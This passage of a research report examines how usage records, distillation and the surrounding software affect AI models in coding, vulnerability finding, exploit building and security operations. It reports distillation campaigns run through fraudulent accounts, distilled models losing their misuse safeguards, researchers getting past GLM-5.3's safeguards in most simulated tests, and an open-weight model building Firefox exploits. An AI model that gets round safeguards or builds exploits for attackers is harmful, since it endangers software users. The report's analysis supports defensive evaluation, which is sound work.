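| Open-weight model from an outside host | nothing | whatever the harness reports back | requests and answers, if it stores them | own work and later results |
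| Open-weight model on the customer's servers | nothing | whatever the harness reports back | no outside host | everything |

A developer that releases a model's weights therefore sees only some of how people use it. Moonshot, for example, still has records from people who use Kimi K3.1 Pro through its paid service. But often only the customer learns, months later, whether the work was any good.

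### What a follower can copy

Copying Cursor's method is not difficult, but finding users is harder. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), from the open-source reinforcement-learning project RLinf, reproduces the method for other developers to use. The method needs records from the current version of the model, so buying another company's old records wouldn't fully replace having current users.

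Some companies, however, have the users but have not developed a leading model. Cursor serves other developers' models and has used its position to build its own.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, running in Cursor's command-line tool, outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the same tool. It also outperformed both models at their lower reasoning settings. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort in Claude Code. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated projects, so these results don't show how much the users' records contributed.

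Cursor had usage records, but it said a shortage of computing power had held back its training, according to The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap*. SpaceX, which controls the AI developer xAI and its Colossus computing centre, agreed to supply the computing power and secured an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. A developer with enough money can therefore buy a company that already has the users.

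A developer can also start by recording how its own staff work. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model performed worse than an ordinary language model that lacked this training. Pull requests leave out the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts and nearly all the moments when the right choice was to change nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and a model trained on them outperformed the ordinary ones. A small set of carefully chosen sessions worked better than a larger, less selective one. GitHub later added data from Microsoft employees, which raised acceptance rates in several programming languages.

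This evidence weakens the claim that a company needs millions of outside users to collect useful records, although few developers employ as many programmers as Microsoft. The kind of records also matters. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, runs large online businesses, but records of what people buy won't help a model learn when to leave a line of code unchanged.

Another model can replace some of the users' judgements. GitHub had a large reasoning model grade suggested edits, which let it train on code even when it had no record of the right edit. This works best when the grader can tell good work from bad, so missing usage records should hold a follower back least on jobs where a program can check the result, and most on jobs where success depends on what a particular person wanted.

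### Learning from another model's answers

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about the practice. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is appealing because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

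Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can copy some of what the teacher's developer has learned from users. If the developer trained the teacher to write shorter answers because users complained about long ones, the student can learn to do the same without being trained on the complaints. But distillation doesn't supply the usage records behind the next improvement, so the student's developer has to return to the teacher for that improvement.

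A developer that trains on a rival's model can return quickly when a new version comes out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which would give DeepSeek rewards for reinforcement learning without any users.

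Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying. The US government has made similar accusations. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) summarises a report alleging that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge over Kimi K3 in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

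People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power. That is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Distillation needs relatively little text. According to Epoch AI, developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

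### What a distilled model may lack

A student model can come close to its teacher on one test and fall far behind on another. Epoch AI gives scores for Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8 percent on the mathematics test MATH, close to R1's 97.3 percent, but it scored 49.1 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond, well below R1's 71.5 percent. Someone who looked only at MATH would think the two models were nearly equal. Part of the difference comes from the student's smaller size, since larger students fell less far behind.

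Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, states the general problem formally. Let T be the teacher, S the student, m the score on the main test, and c some other ability that matters in use. Developers often assume that

m(S) ≈ m(T) implies c(S) ≈ c(T)

but training a student to match the teacher's answers constrains only what those answers reveal, on the kinds of questions the developer asked. Wang's examples of c include knowing when not to answer, choosing when to use a tool, and recovering from a failed attempt.

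A student model trained on a teacher's successful runs may struggle to recover from its own mistakes because it has seen few examples of them. Once it makes one, it is in a situation its training didn't cover, and further errors can follow. Developers can fix this by letting the student practise tasks and rewarding it for completing them. Epoch AI points out that developers generally need this kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning anyway. It requires computing power and suitable tasks, but not necessarily users.

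Researchers have measured some of these losses. MetaCompress, a method Wang cites, changes a program in ways that shouldn't affect a code model's answer, then checks whether the student still behaves like its teacher. It found differences in up to 62 percent of cases that ordinary accuracy tests missed. Under deliberate attacks, students' performance fell by up to 285 percent more than their teachers' did. Both figures are the worst results from models compressed for coding tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how much a model like Kimi K3 has lost. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a student can generalise well even when its probabilities for possible answers differ considerably from its teacher's.

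Distillation can also help a model on unfamiliar material. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) measured how well students predicted text after learning from a teacher during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The largest improvement was 8.9 percent on text unlike the training data and 4.3 percent on text like it. This doesn't contradict Wang, because a student can do better than it would have without a teacher and still lack some of the teacher's abilities.

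Some losses don't make a model less capable. Anthropic expects that distilled models won't retain its safeguards against misuse. A distilled model that refuses less often than the original may be more useful to someone who wants help with an attack.

### Separating experience from computing power

It is unclear how much of the leading developers' advantage comes from usage records. Companies with many users also earn more, which they can spend on computing power, researchers and other data. If their models work better in practice, any of these could be the reason. In its analysis, Epoch AI considers computing power, original research, copied ideas and distillation, and concludes that computing power matters most, but it doesn't estimate the effect of usage feedback separately.

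The Composer test comes closer, because it compares versions of one model on real users. But the newer version had received more training than the older one, and the same amount of extra training on simulated projects might have produced the same gain. To find out, Cursor could train two copies of Composer with equal computing power, one on live users' responses and the other on simulated tasks graded by a model, then give both to new users. If users kept about as much of the code from each, a follower could make up for its lack of usage records by spending more on simulation.

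## Finding software vulnerabilities: the model or the system around it

In 2026 several security companies tested different models, inside different systems, on the same few flaws in widely used software. Their results make it easier to distinguish the model's effect from the system's than most product comparisons do. The companies still disagreed about what the results showed, partly because they had tested different stages of the work.

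### What the work involves and what tests cover

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse. Removing one takes five stages:

1. Search: choose which parts of the program to examine, often out of millions of lines.
2. Recognition: see that a particular piece of code is flawed.
3. Checking: discard false alarms and judge how serious the real flaws are.
4. Repair: write a fix that works and breaks nothing else.
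5. Acceptance: convince the program's maintainers that the report is genuine, so that they ship a fix.

Attackers skip repair and acceptance and build an exploit instead.

A typical test starts from a known flaw because the tester needs an answer to mark against. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of finding known vulnerabilities. CyberGym covers recognition and some of the search, but no maintainer has to accept the result. Models can tie at one stage and differ widely at another. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports scores that Z.ai published for its GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two nearly tied on CyberGym, at 84.5 and 83.8 percent, but on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0.

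### The Mythos Preview showcase

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but it could describe very few of them because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 percent. The dispute centred on two of the public cases. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider take full control of a machine. The other, which is much harder to see, was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine.

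The system around the model was simple. Mythos Preview ran in Claude Code on a sealed copy of the program, with an instruction that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the most promising, and could run the program to test their suspicions. A final agent judged whether each report was real and important, and professional contractors checked the most severe reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

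A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* calls this impressive but incomplete. Without knowing the false alarm rate in the model's unfiltered output, outsiders can't tell whether the showcase examples are representative.

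### AISLE's tests on isolated code

The security company AISLE responded within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the one FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, with some notes on where its data came from. All eight recognised the flaw in a single reply, without tools. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. On the OpenBSD flaw, only the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b gave the full explanation, even though the prompt hinted at where to look. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code sound.

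A reader then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version:

| Model | Flawed code: runs that found the flaw | Repaired code: runs that called it safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
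| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. The last three models called all the code vulnerable, so their perfect record on the flawed code is weak evidence that they could tell it from the repaired code. They described the real flaw correctly when it was there, but on the repaired code they invented reasons why the fix didn't work.

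Fort concludes that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He means the lasting advantage belongs to whoever can pick out the right code, weed out false alarms and earn maintainers' trust. Fort founded AISLE, which builds and operates such a system, so the conclusion suits his business. He did publish the full transcripts, including those that count against the models.

The experiment can't establish that conclusion by itself. The models were given the isolated code, so they didn't have to search for it, and they answered plain prompts, so the test included no system to compare with the model. It does establish that many models can recognise this flaw once somebody shows them where it is. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on how well the same models would do in an unaided scan. He replies that a well-designed system would narrow the code down in the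 same way, but his first tests assumed this instead of checking it.

A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Mythos had, in effect, searched a continent for gold, while AISLE had led the small models to one acre and asked whether it held any. The commenter predicted that a small model run on all of FreeBSD would find the flaw, but would also produce so much nonsense that finding it wouldn't matter.

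### How false alarms add up

An invented example shows why the nonsense matters so much. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a real flaw. A scanner catches all 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound functions:

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms

The maintainers receive about 510 reports, and about 2 percent of them are real. If each report takes an hour to check, they spend 51 hours for every flaw they find.

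Two measures describe this. Recall is the share of real flaws that the scanner finds, here 100 percent. Precision is the share of its reports that are real, here 2 percent. If r is the recall, f the share of sound functions that it flags, and q the share of all functions that contain a flaw, then

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

When flaws are rare, q is tiny and a scanner's usefulness depends almost entirely on f. A benchmark with equal numbers of flawed and sound functions hides this. The scanner in the example would score 97.5 percent on such a test, and a rival that flagged only 0.5 percent of sound functions would score 99.75 percent. The two look nearly tied, but in the full program the rival would produce 50 false alarms instead of 500.

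A second stage can make up for a poor first one. If a checker keeps 9 of the 10 real flaws and rejects 95 percent of the false alarms, the maintainers get about 34 reports, of which 9 are real. The checker can be the same model given a different question, as long as it doesn't repeat its earlier mistakes. Asking GPT-OSS-20b the same question again would not have helped, since it gave the same wrong answer about the repaired code three times.

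Running a program under a standard detection tool reveals errors in how it handles memory, which is a better check for these flaws than any model's opinion. Carlini and colleagues note that Mozilla confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found this way. The tool can't detect that a website is showing one customer another's records, because the program makes no memory error when it does this.

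### Putting the search back

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, repeated the test but gave the models less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports eight attempts by each of five models, first with the whole file containing the flaw and then with only the flawed function. With the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 never reported the right flaw as its main finding, while GPT-5.4 did twice. With only the function, both explained the flaw largely correctly in all eight attempts. No model reliably found the OpenBSD flaw in the whole file, and Opus 4.6 missed it every time.

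Vidoc Security also gave models the right file, but its system first had the model plan the review and split the file into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk. Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, whereas the same model had found it in none of eight in Semgrep's test. The two tests used different prompts and marking schemes, but the gap suggests that dividing up the file made a large difference. It also supports Fort's claim that software can do some of the isolating.

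GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all three of its runs in the same Vidoc system, which suggests the model mattered there, but with so few runs the difference could be luck. If three of the two models' six runs succeeded at random, all three successes would come from the same model one time in ten. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, and neither fully reproduced the showcase flaws in the video software FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc's FreeBSD run split the file into 42 chunks, and Vidoc did not report how many false alarms the other 41 produced.

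AISLE answered the criticism by scanning the whole kernel (the core) of the FreeBSD operating system. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple scanner. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing, looks for flaws, and reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds while searching the rest of the code for evidence. Fort ran it on about 35,000 files, or 7.5 million lines, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. AISLE then used people and stronger coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 findings that the scanner rated most likely to be real. Several were real, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. All the work, including tests of other models, cost under $100 in model fees.

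The scanner also improved how the small models handled repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b, which had wrongly flagged the repaired function in every run, correctly passed the repaired file in all three runs inside the scanner, but it found the flaw in the unrepaired file in only two of three runs. Fort says that the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found, so cheap models and wide coverage can't do everything a more elaborate system does.

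In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Both missed the showcase flaw at first. Google's Gemma 4 31B then caught it in all 17 repeated scans of the file, so its first miss was bad luck. False alarms were the lasting problem, as only one of the 30 findings approved in Gemma's full run was a real defect. The researcher then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This cut the list from 30 to 5, and when the researcher fed in the showcase flaw separately, the new stage kept it in five runs out of five. The Hacker News prediction was right about the false alarms, but a modest change to the system removed most of them.

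In August, Semgrep published a larger test on 144 known access-control flaws, the kind that let a user see somebody else's data. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, in Anthropic's security product | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
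| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 71.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |

The comparison is unfair to Mythos, which was available only in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep graded its answers by a different method. The same study found that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, more than the gap between any two models tested without special software. One of those harnesses may have been Semgrep's own product, which the company has an interest in promoting. Even so, the table shows that using Mythos, the most feared model in security, doesn't guarantee finding the most flaws.

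### From a finding to an accepted fix

Anthropic's follow-up to the showcase partly met the demand for a false-alarm rate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 issues in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. According to the update, which longform.social quotes, 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real, and 1,094 (62.4 percent) deserved the high or critical rating. These rates are far better than the 2 percent in the invented example. But the findings had already passed through Anthropic's filters, so the rates measure the model and the system together.

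Fixing the flaws was much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects, which had fixed 97 of them, according to figures from the company's public ledger reproduced in Openwall (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found it suspicious that almost none had a fix and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Five months into the programme, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and calculated that only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer.

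Anthropic says human review limits the pace. Maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. This is plausible, since Fort says similar reports led the curl project, whose program transfers data for billions of devices, to stop paying people for reporting bugs.

Mozilla, which has its own security staff, moved much faster. It fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Not all of those fixes came from Mythos, but the contrast with the 97 fixes in other projects suggests that the pace of repair depends more on the receiving organisation than on the model. Earlier in the year, Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities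 in two weeks, and Anthropic credits Mozilla with helping it understand which findings were worth reporting.

Public credits for accepted findings let outsiders compare whole systems. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts entries in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities:

- In FreeBSD, Anthropic and AISLE had three each. AISLE found its three after Anthropic's showcase flaw had been repaired.
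- In OpenSSL's April release, AISLE had five and Anthropic one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.
- In curl, a Mythos scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Its maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing".

Fort later added that AISLE had received six CVE entries for curl flaws that Mythos had missed.

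Maintainers decided which findings to accept, so the counts cover every stage up to acceptance. But they aren't adjusted for effort. Nobody outside the companies knows how many hours or dollars each spent on each program, and AISLE had been examining OpenSSL since 2025. Fort also chose which programs to compare, and many of Anthropic's findings were still secret. The counts show that a specialist company without Mythos can match Anthropic's public record on some important software, but not that small models can, because AISLE uses a range of models and has used Anthropic's.

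### Turning a flaw into an attack

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern in testing Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. There is strong evidence that this ability depended on the model. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic asked it to exploit known Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Fort doesn't dispute this advantage. He claims to match Mythos only at finding flaws, and his tests never required a model to build a working exploit.

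By October, an open-weight model could do such work from start to finish. Mozilla publishes its security fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update, so anyone can read about a flaw that most copies of the browser still have. Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 each current version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough for the attacker to obtain a file from the visitor's computer. The target was a current product with its normal defences, unlike the simulated networks in AISI's tests.

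The system around GLM-5.3 was small. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model had a few simple tools and received no help after the first instruction. It had to work out for itself which changes were security fixes, because Mozilla describes them as ordinary improvements. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. To attack the most recent versions, the model also needed an unpublished flaw, which Epoch AI reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

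The $1,000 leaves out preparation costs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and a realistic offline copy of the environment. The six successful attacks account for about $6,000 of that. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay for some preparation, though probably less than researchers who were also running experiments. Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a successful attack, but they warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might change that.

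Published fixes also narrowed GLM-5.3's search, much as AISLE had narrowed the search for its small models by isolating a function. Unlike AISLE's help, the fixes are also available to real attackers, so using them doesn't make the test less realistic. But the test doesn't measure how well GLM-5.3 would find and exploit flaws in Firefox without such clues.

Anthropic reports that its closed model, Mythos Preview, built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. That result is only roughly comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, and doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model, because Epoch AI needed only one success per version and accepted the theft of a file, whereas Anthropic required the exploit to run code. But GLM-5.3 had clearly reached a level that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. No provider's safeguards stopped Epoch AI's experiments,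 and Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's own safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests.

### Where the model matters and where the system does

Recognising a plain flaw in isolated code depends little on the model, since even the smallest model in AISLE's test could do it. Models still differ in how well they recognise subtle flaws, as the OpenBSD results suggest, and in how well they build exploits. Searching for flaws and removing false alarms depend heavily on the system. The same model got different results when the system divided files into chunks, added review rounds or ran the program. A better model needs less of this help but can still benefit from it. Getting reports accepted depends mostly on people, especially on whether maintainers have time to read them and design fixes. None of these comparisons separately measured how well different models write fixes.

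The argument from deployment is therefore stronger for defenders than for attackers. A defender who switches to an open-weight model with the same benchmark score still needs a good way to check its findings and staff who can fix the flaws. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can weed out false alarms automatically by testing exploits on a private copy of the program. GLM-5.3 needed only a few tools and a single instruction to attack Firefox, so forecasters shouldn't assume attackers will take long to build the systems defenders need.

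## Defending a live network: what local data and analysts add

To defend themselves, organisations have to fix flaws in software and also notice when somebody is using a flaw or a stolen password against them. A team called the security operations centre (SOC) monitors the organisation's computers and accounts for such attacks. Detection rules search the operational telemetry for suspicious patterns and raise an alert at each match. Analysts then have to pick out the few alerts that aren't harmless.

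### One alert, from detection to response

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the security operations center (SOC) of a large university. One of the SOC's rules fires when a device contacts a web address typical of Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. An intruder could use such a tunnel to keep access to the network.

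A junior analyst takes the alert as a ticket. She checks whether the outside address appears in databases of known threats, then searches the SOC's central log system for the internal address that made the connection. Internal addresses pass from one device to another, so she checks another record to see which device had that address at the time, and a register to find the device's owner. Then she closes the ticket as harmless or passes it to senior analysts. If they confirm an intrusion, they may disable the user's account, disconnect the machine, remove malicious files and install missing updates.

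The analyst spends most of her time copying values from one system to the next, and very little on the decision. Two of the researchers, who worked as analysts in the security operations center (SOC), therefore built an AI agent called the Companion to do the lookups and draft the report. The Companion can read data but can't change anything. The analyst checks the draft, decides the verdict and signs the report.

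### Facts that the tools don't hold

Six analysts used the Companion on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026. It labeled 40 of the alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the tunnel rule. Students at the university run their own devices, and tunnels on those devices are normal. The analysts knew this, but none of the Companion's tools contained that information. A stronger model given only the same alert would have lacked it too. A harness that let the model tally how analysts had closed earlier tunnel alerts might have solved the problem.

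The Companion also lacked other local facts. On 12 tickets its lookups returned nothing, and the analyst filled in the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand. On seven tickets it labeled activity malicious that the analyst considered harmless. Banstola and colleagues count only one of these as a clear error by the Companion. In four of the others, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the disagreement was about whether a failed attack from an address with a clean reputation should count as malicious. SOCs can reasonably have different policies on that, so no general test can have a single correct answer for it.

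### When analysts accept the model's work

The analysts hardly used the Companion in its first four weeks. They didn't trust its written account of what a database had returned, and one insisted on repeating every lookup. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The model investigated as before, but in the last four weeks the analysts used the Companion on 47.9 percent of the SOC's tickets. Banstola and colleagues saw the largest change just after the screenshots were added, although the analysts were also getting used to the tool and the researchers later improved the report's layout.

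Analysts who trusted the Companion's evidence didn't always accept its conclusion. Analysts used at least part of the draft text on 98 of the 108 tickets but agreed with the verdict on only 72. On 34 tickets, they deleted the Companion's recommended action.

Analysts could also write their own standing instructions for the agent. The median similarity between draft and final report was 98.2 percent with analysts' own instructions and 69.8 percent with the original ones. A report written from scratch still scored about 50 percent because it described the same incident. The analysts who wrote instructions may have liked the tool more to begin with, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

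The three heaviest users thought the Companion saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the savings at 30 to 50 percent. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion and estimated that the usual ticket took 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes with it and estimated 8 minutes by hand for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. These figures are rough because nobody had timed the manual work and the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion.

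Like Databricks, a SOC keeps its records and staff when it switches models. But another SOC can't easily copy what this one built. The researchers spent months learning the work before they offered the tool to other analysts, and they can't publish its code because the instructions in it reveal which attacks the SOC would miss.

### A chatbot with no access to the network

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler arrangement at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 45 analysts sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4 through a chat page. Roughly 31 percent were about computer commands, usually what one did. Requests for help with writing made up 22 percent, and questions about code 11 percent. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, which summarises the research, reports that analysts preferred evidence and context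 that helped them make their own decisions.

Daily use grew from fewer than 10 queries to more than 30, but it was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users. The analysts had volunteered, and the study examined what they asked. It is good evidence of what analysts want from a model, but it doesn't show how much a model improves their work, because it didn't measure whether they caught more attacks or closed tickets faster.

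The model couldn't reach eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. The Companion had far more access because it ran on a machine inside the university's SOC, mostly using the open-weight model GLM-4.7-Flash, so internal addresses and students' names didn't have to leave the network. If a SOC won't send its logs to an outside company, a weaker model that it can run itself may be more useful than a stronger one without access to them.

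### Incident times at Microsoft's customers

Microsoft's Security Copilot summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts and writes log searches. Its effect on speed was the subject of an early study by three of the company's own researchers, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. They compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. For each group they measured how long analysts took to resolve an incident before and after the adoption date:

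reduction = 1 − (adopters' time after / before) / (other organisations' time after / before)

Suppose adopters' time falls from 100 minutes to 84, while other organisations' time rises from 100 to 120 because attacks have become harder to investigate. The ratio is 0.84 / 1.20 = 0.70, so adopters take 30 percent less time than they otherwise would have.

That is close to the real result. Three months after adoption, Copilot's customers resolved incidents 30.13 percent faster by this measure. The difference was not statistically significant in the first two months. The three-month estimate is imprecise, since the reported standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to about 51 percent.

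Even an exact figure would not show whether Copilot caused the improvement. Bono and colleagues point out that an organisation whose security budget grows might buy Copilot and hire analysts or buy other software at the same time. The organisations that expect the greatest benefit are also the most likely to buy it. The study measured only speed, which also improves when analysts close incidents carelessly.

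Microsoft avoided the budget problem in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) by choosing at random who could use Copilot. Administrators with access were 34.53 percent more accurate and took 29.79 percent less time. These are also the vendor's own figures, and they come from set tasks rather than analysts' work on a live network. Both studies compare having Copilot with not having it, so they can't show the effect of changing the model inside it.

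### Benchmarks built from security logs

Log-based benchmarks can compare models, but the organisation they use has to be invented. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) simulates eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House. An agent searches 57 tables of the company's logs to answer questions about each attack. It earns 1 for a correct answer and less for finding only some of the evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Both are 2025 models, so current ones may well score higher.

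Wu and colleagues also kept the model fixed, using the older GPT-4o, and changed the data it could search:

| Data available to GPT-4o | Logs from one attack | Logs from the whole 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The high scores for alerts alone are partly an artefact, because the researchers built the questions from the alert records. The fall from 0.260 to 0.213 is more informative because it shows how much worse an agent does when the organisation's detection rules miss an attack and only the raw logs record it.

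Past cases made a larger difference. In another test, the agent received lessons and examples drawn from earlier practice questions, which raised GPT-4o's score from 0.260 to 0.390 and that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 0.165 to 0.311. GPT-4o-mini with past cases therefore outperformed GPT-4o without them. The benefit was much smaller for o3-mini, which rose from 0.219 to 0.265. The practice questions came from the same fictional company as the test questions, so they gave the agent roughly the advantage that a real SOC gets from its old tickets.

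Other benchmarks leave such history out. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) removed company names, user names and long background descriptions from its test cases so that models couldn't recall published solutions. This precaution is sensible, but it also removes the kind of background facts that resolved the university's tunnel alerts.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models with multiple-choice questions. Models released before GPT-5 answered 23 to 34 percent correctly on the behaviour of malicious programs and 43 to 53 percent on reports about attackers. Deason and colleagues think the scores are useful for comparing models' reasoning, but warn against using them to forecast how well a model will perform in a particular organisation. They expect organisations to want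 tests built from their own data.

Asking an agent a question also reveals that there is something to find. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) instead gave agents between 75,000 and 135,000 log records and asked them to mark the malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly marked 3.8 percent of them on average. Its predecessor had scored 0.606 on Alpine Ski House's questions. The two scoring methods differ, but a SOC that bought a model because it did well on the questions could be badly disappointed when the model had to search for intruders without them.

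### Same alerts, different agent designs

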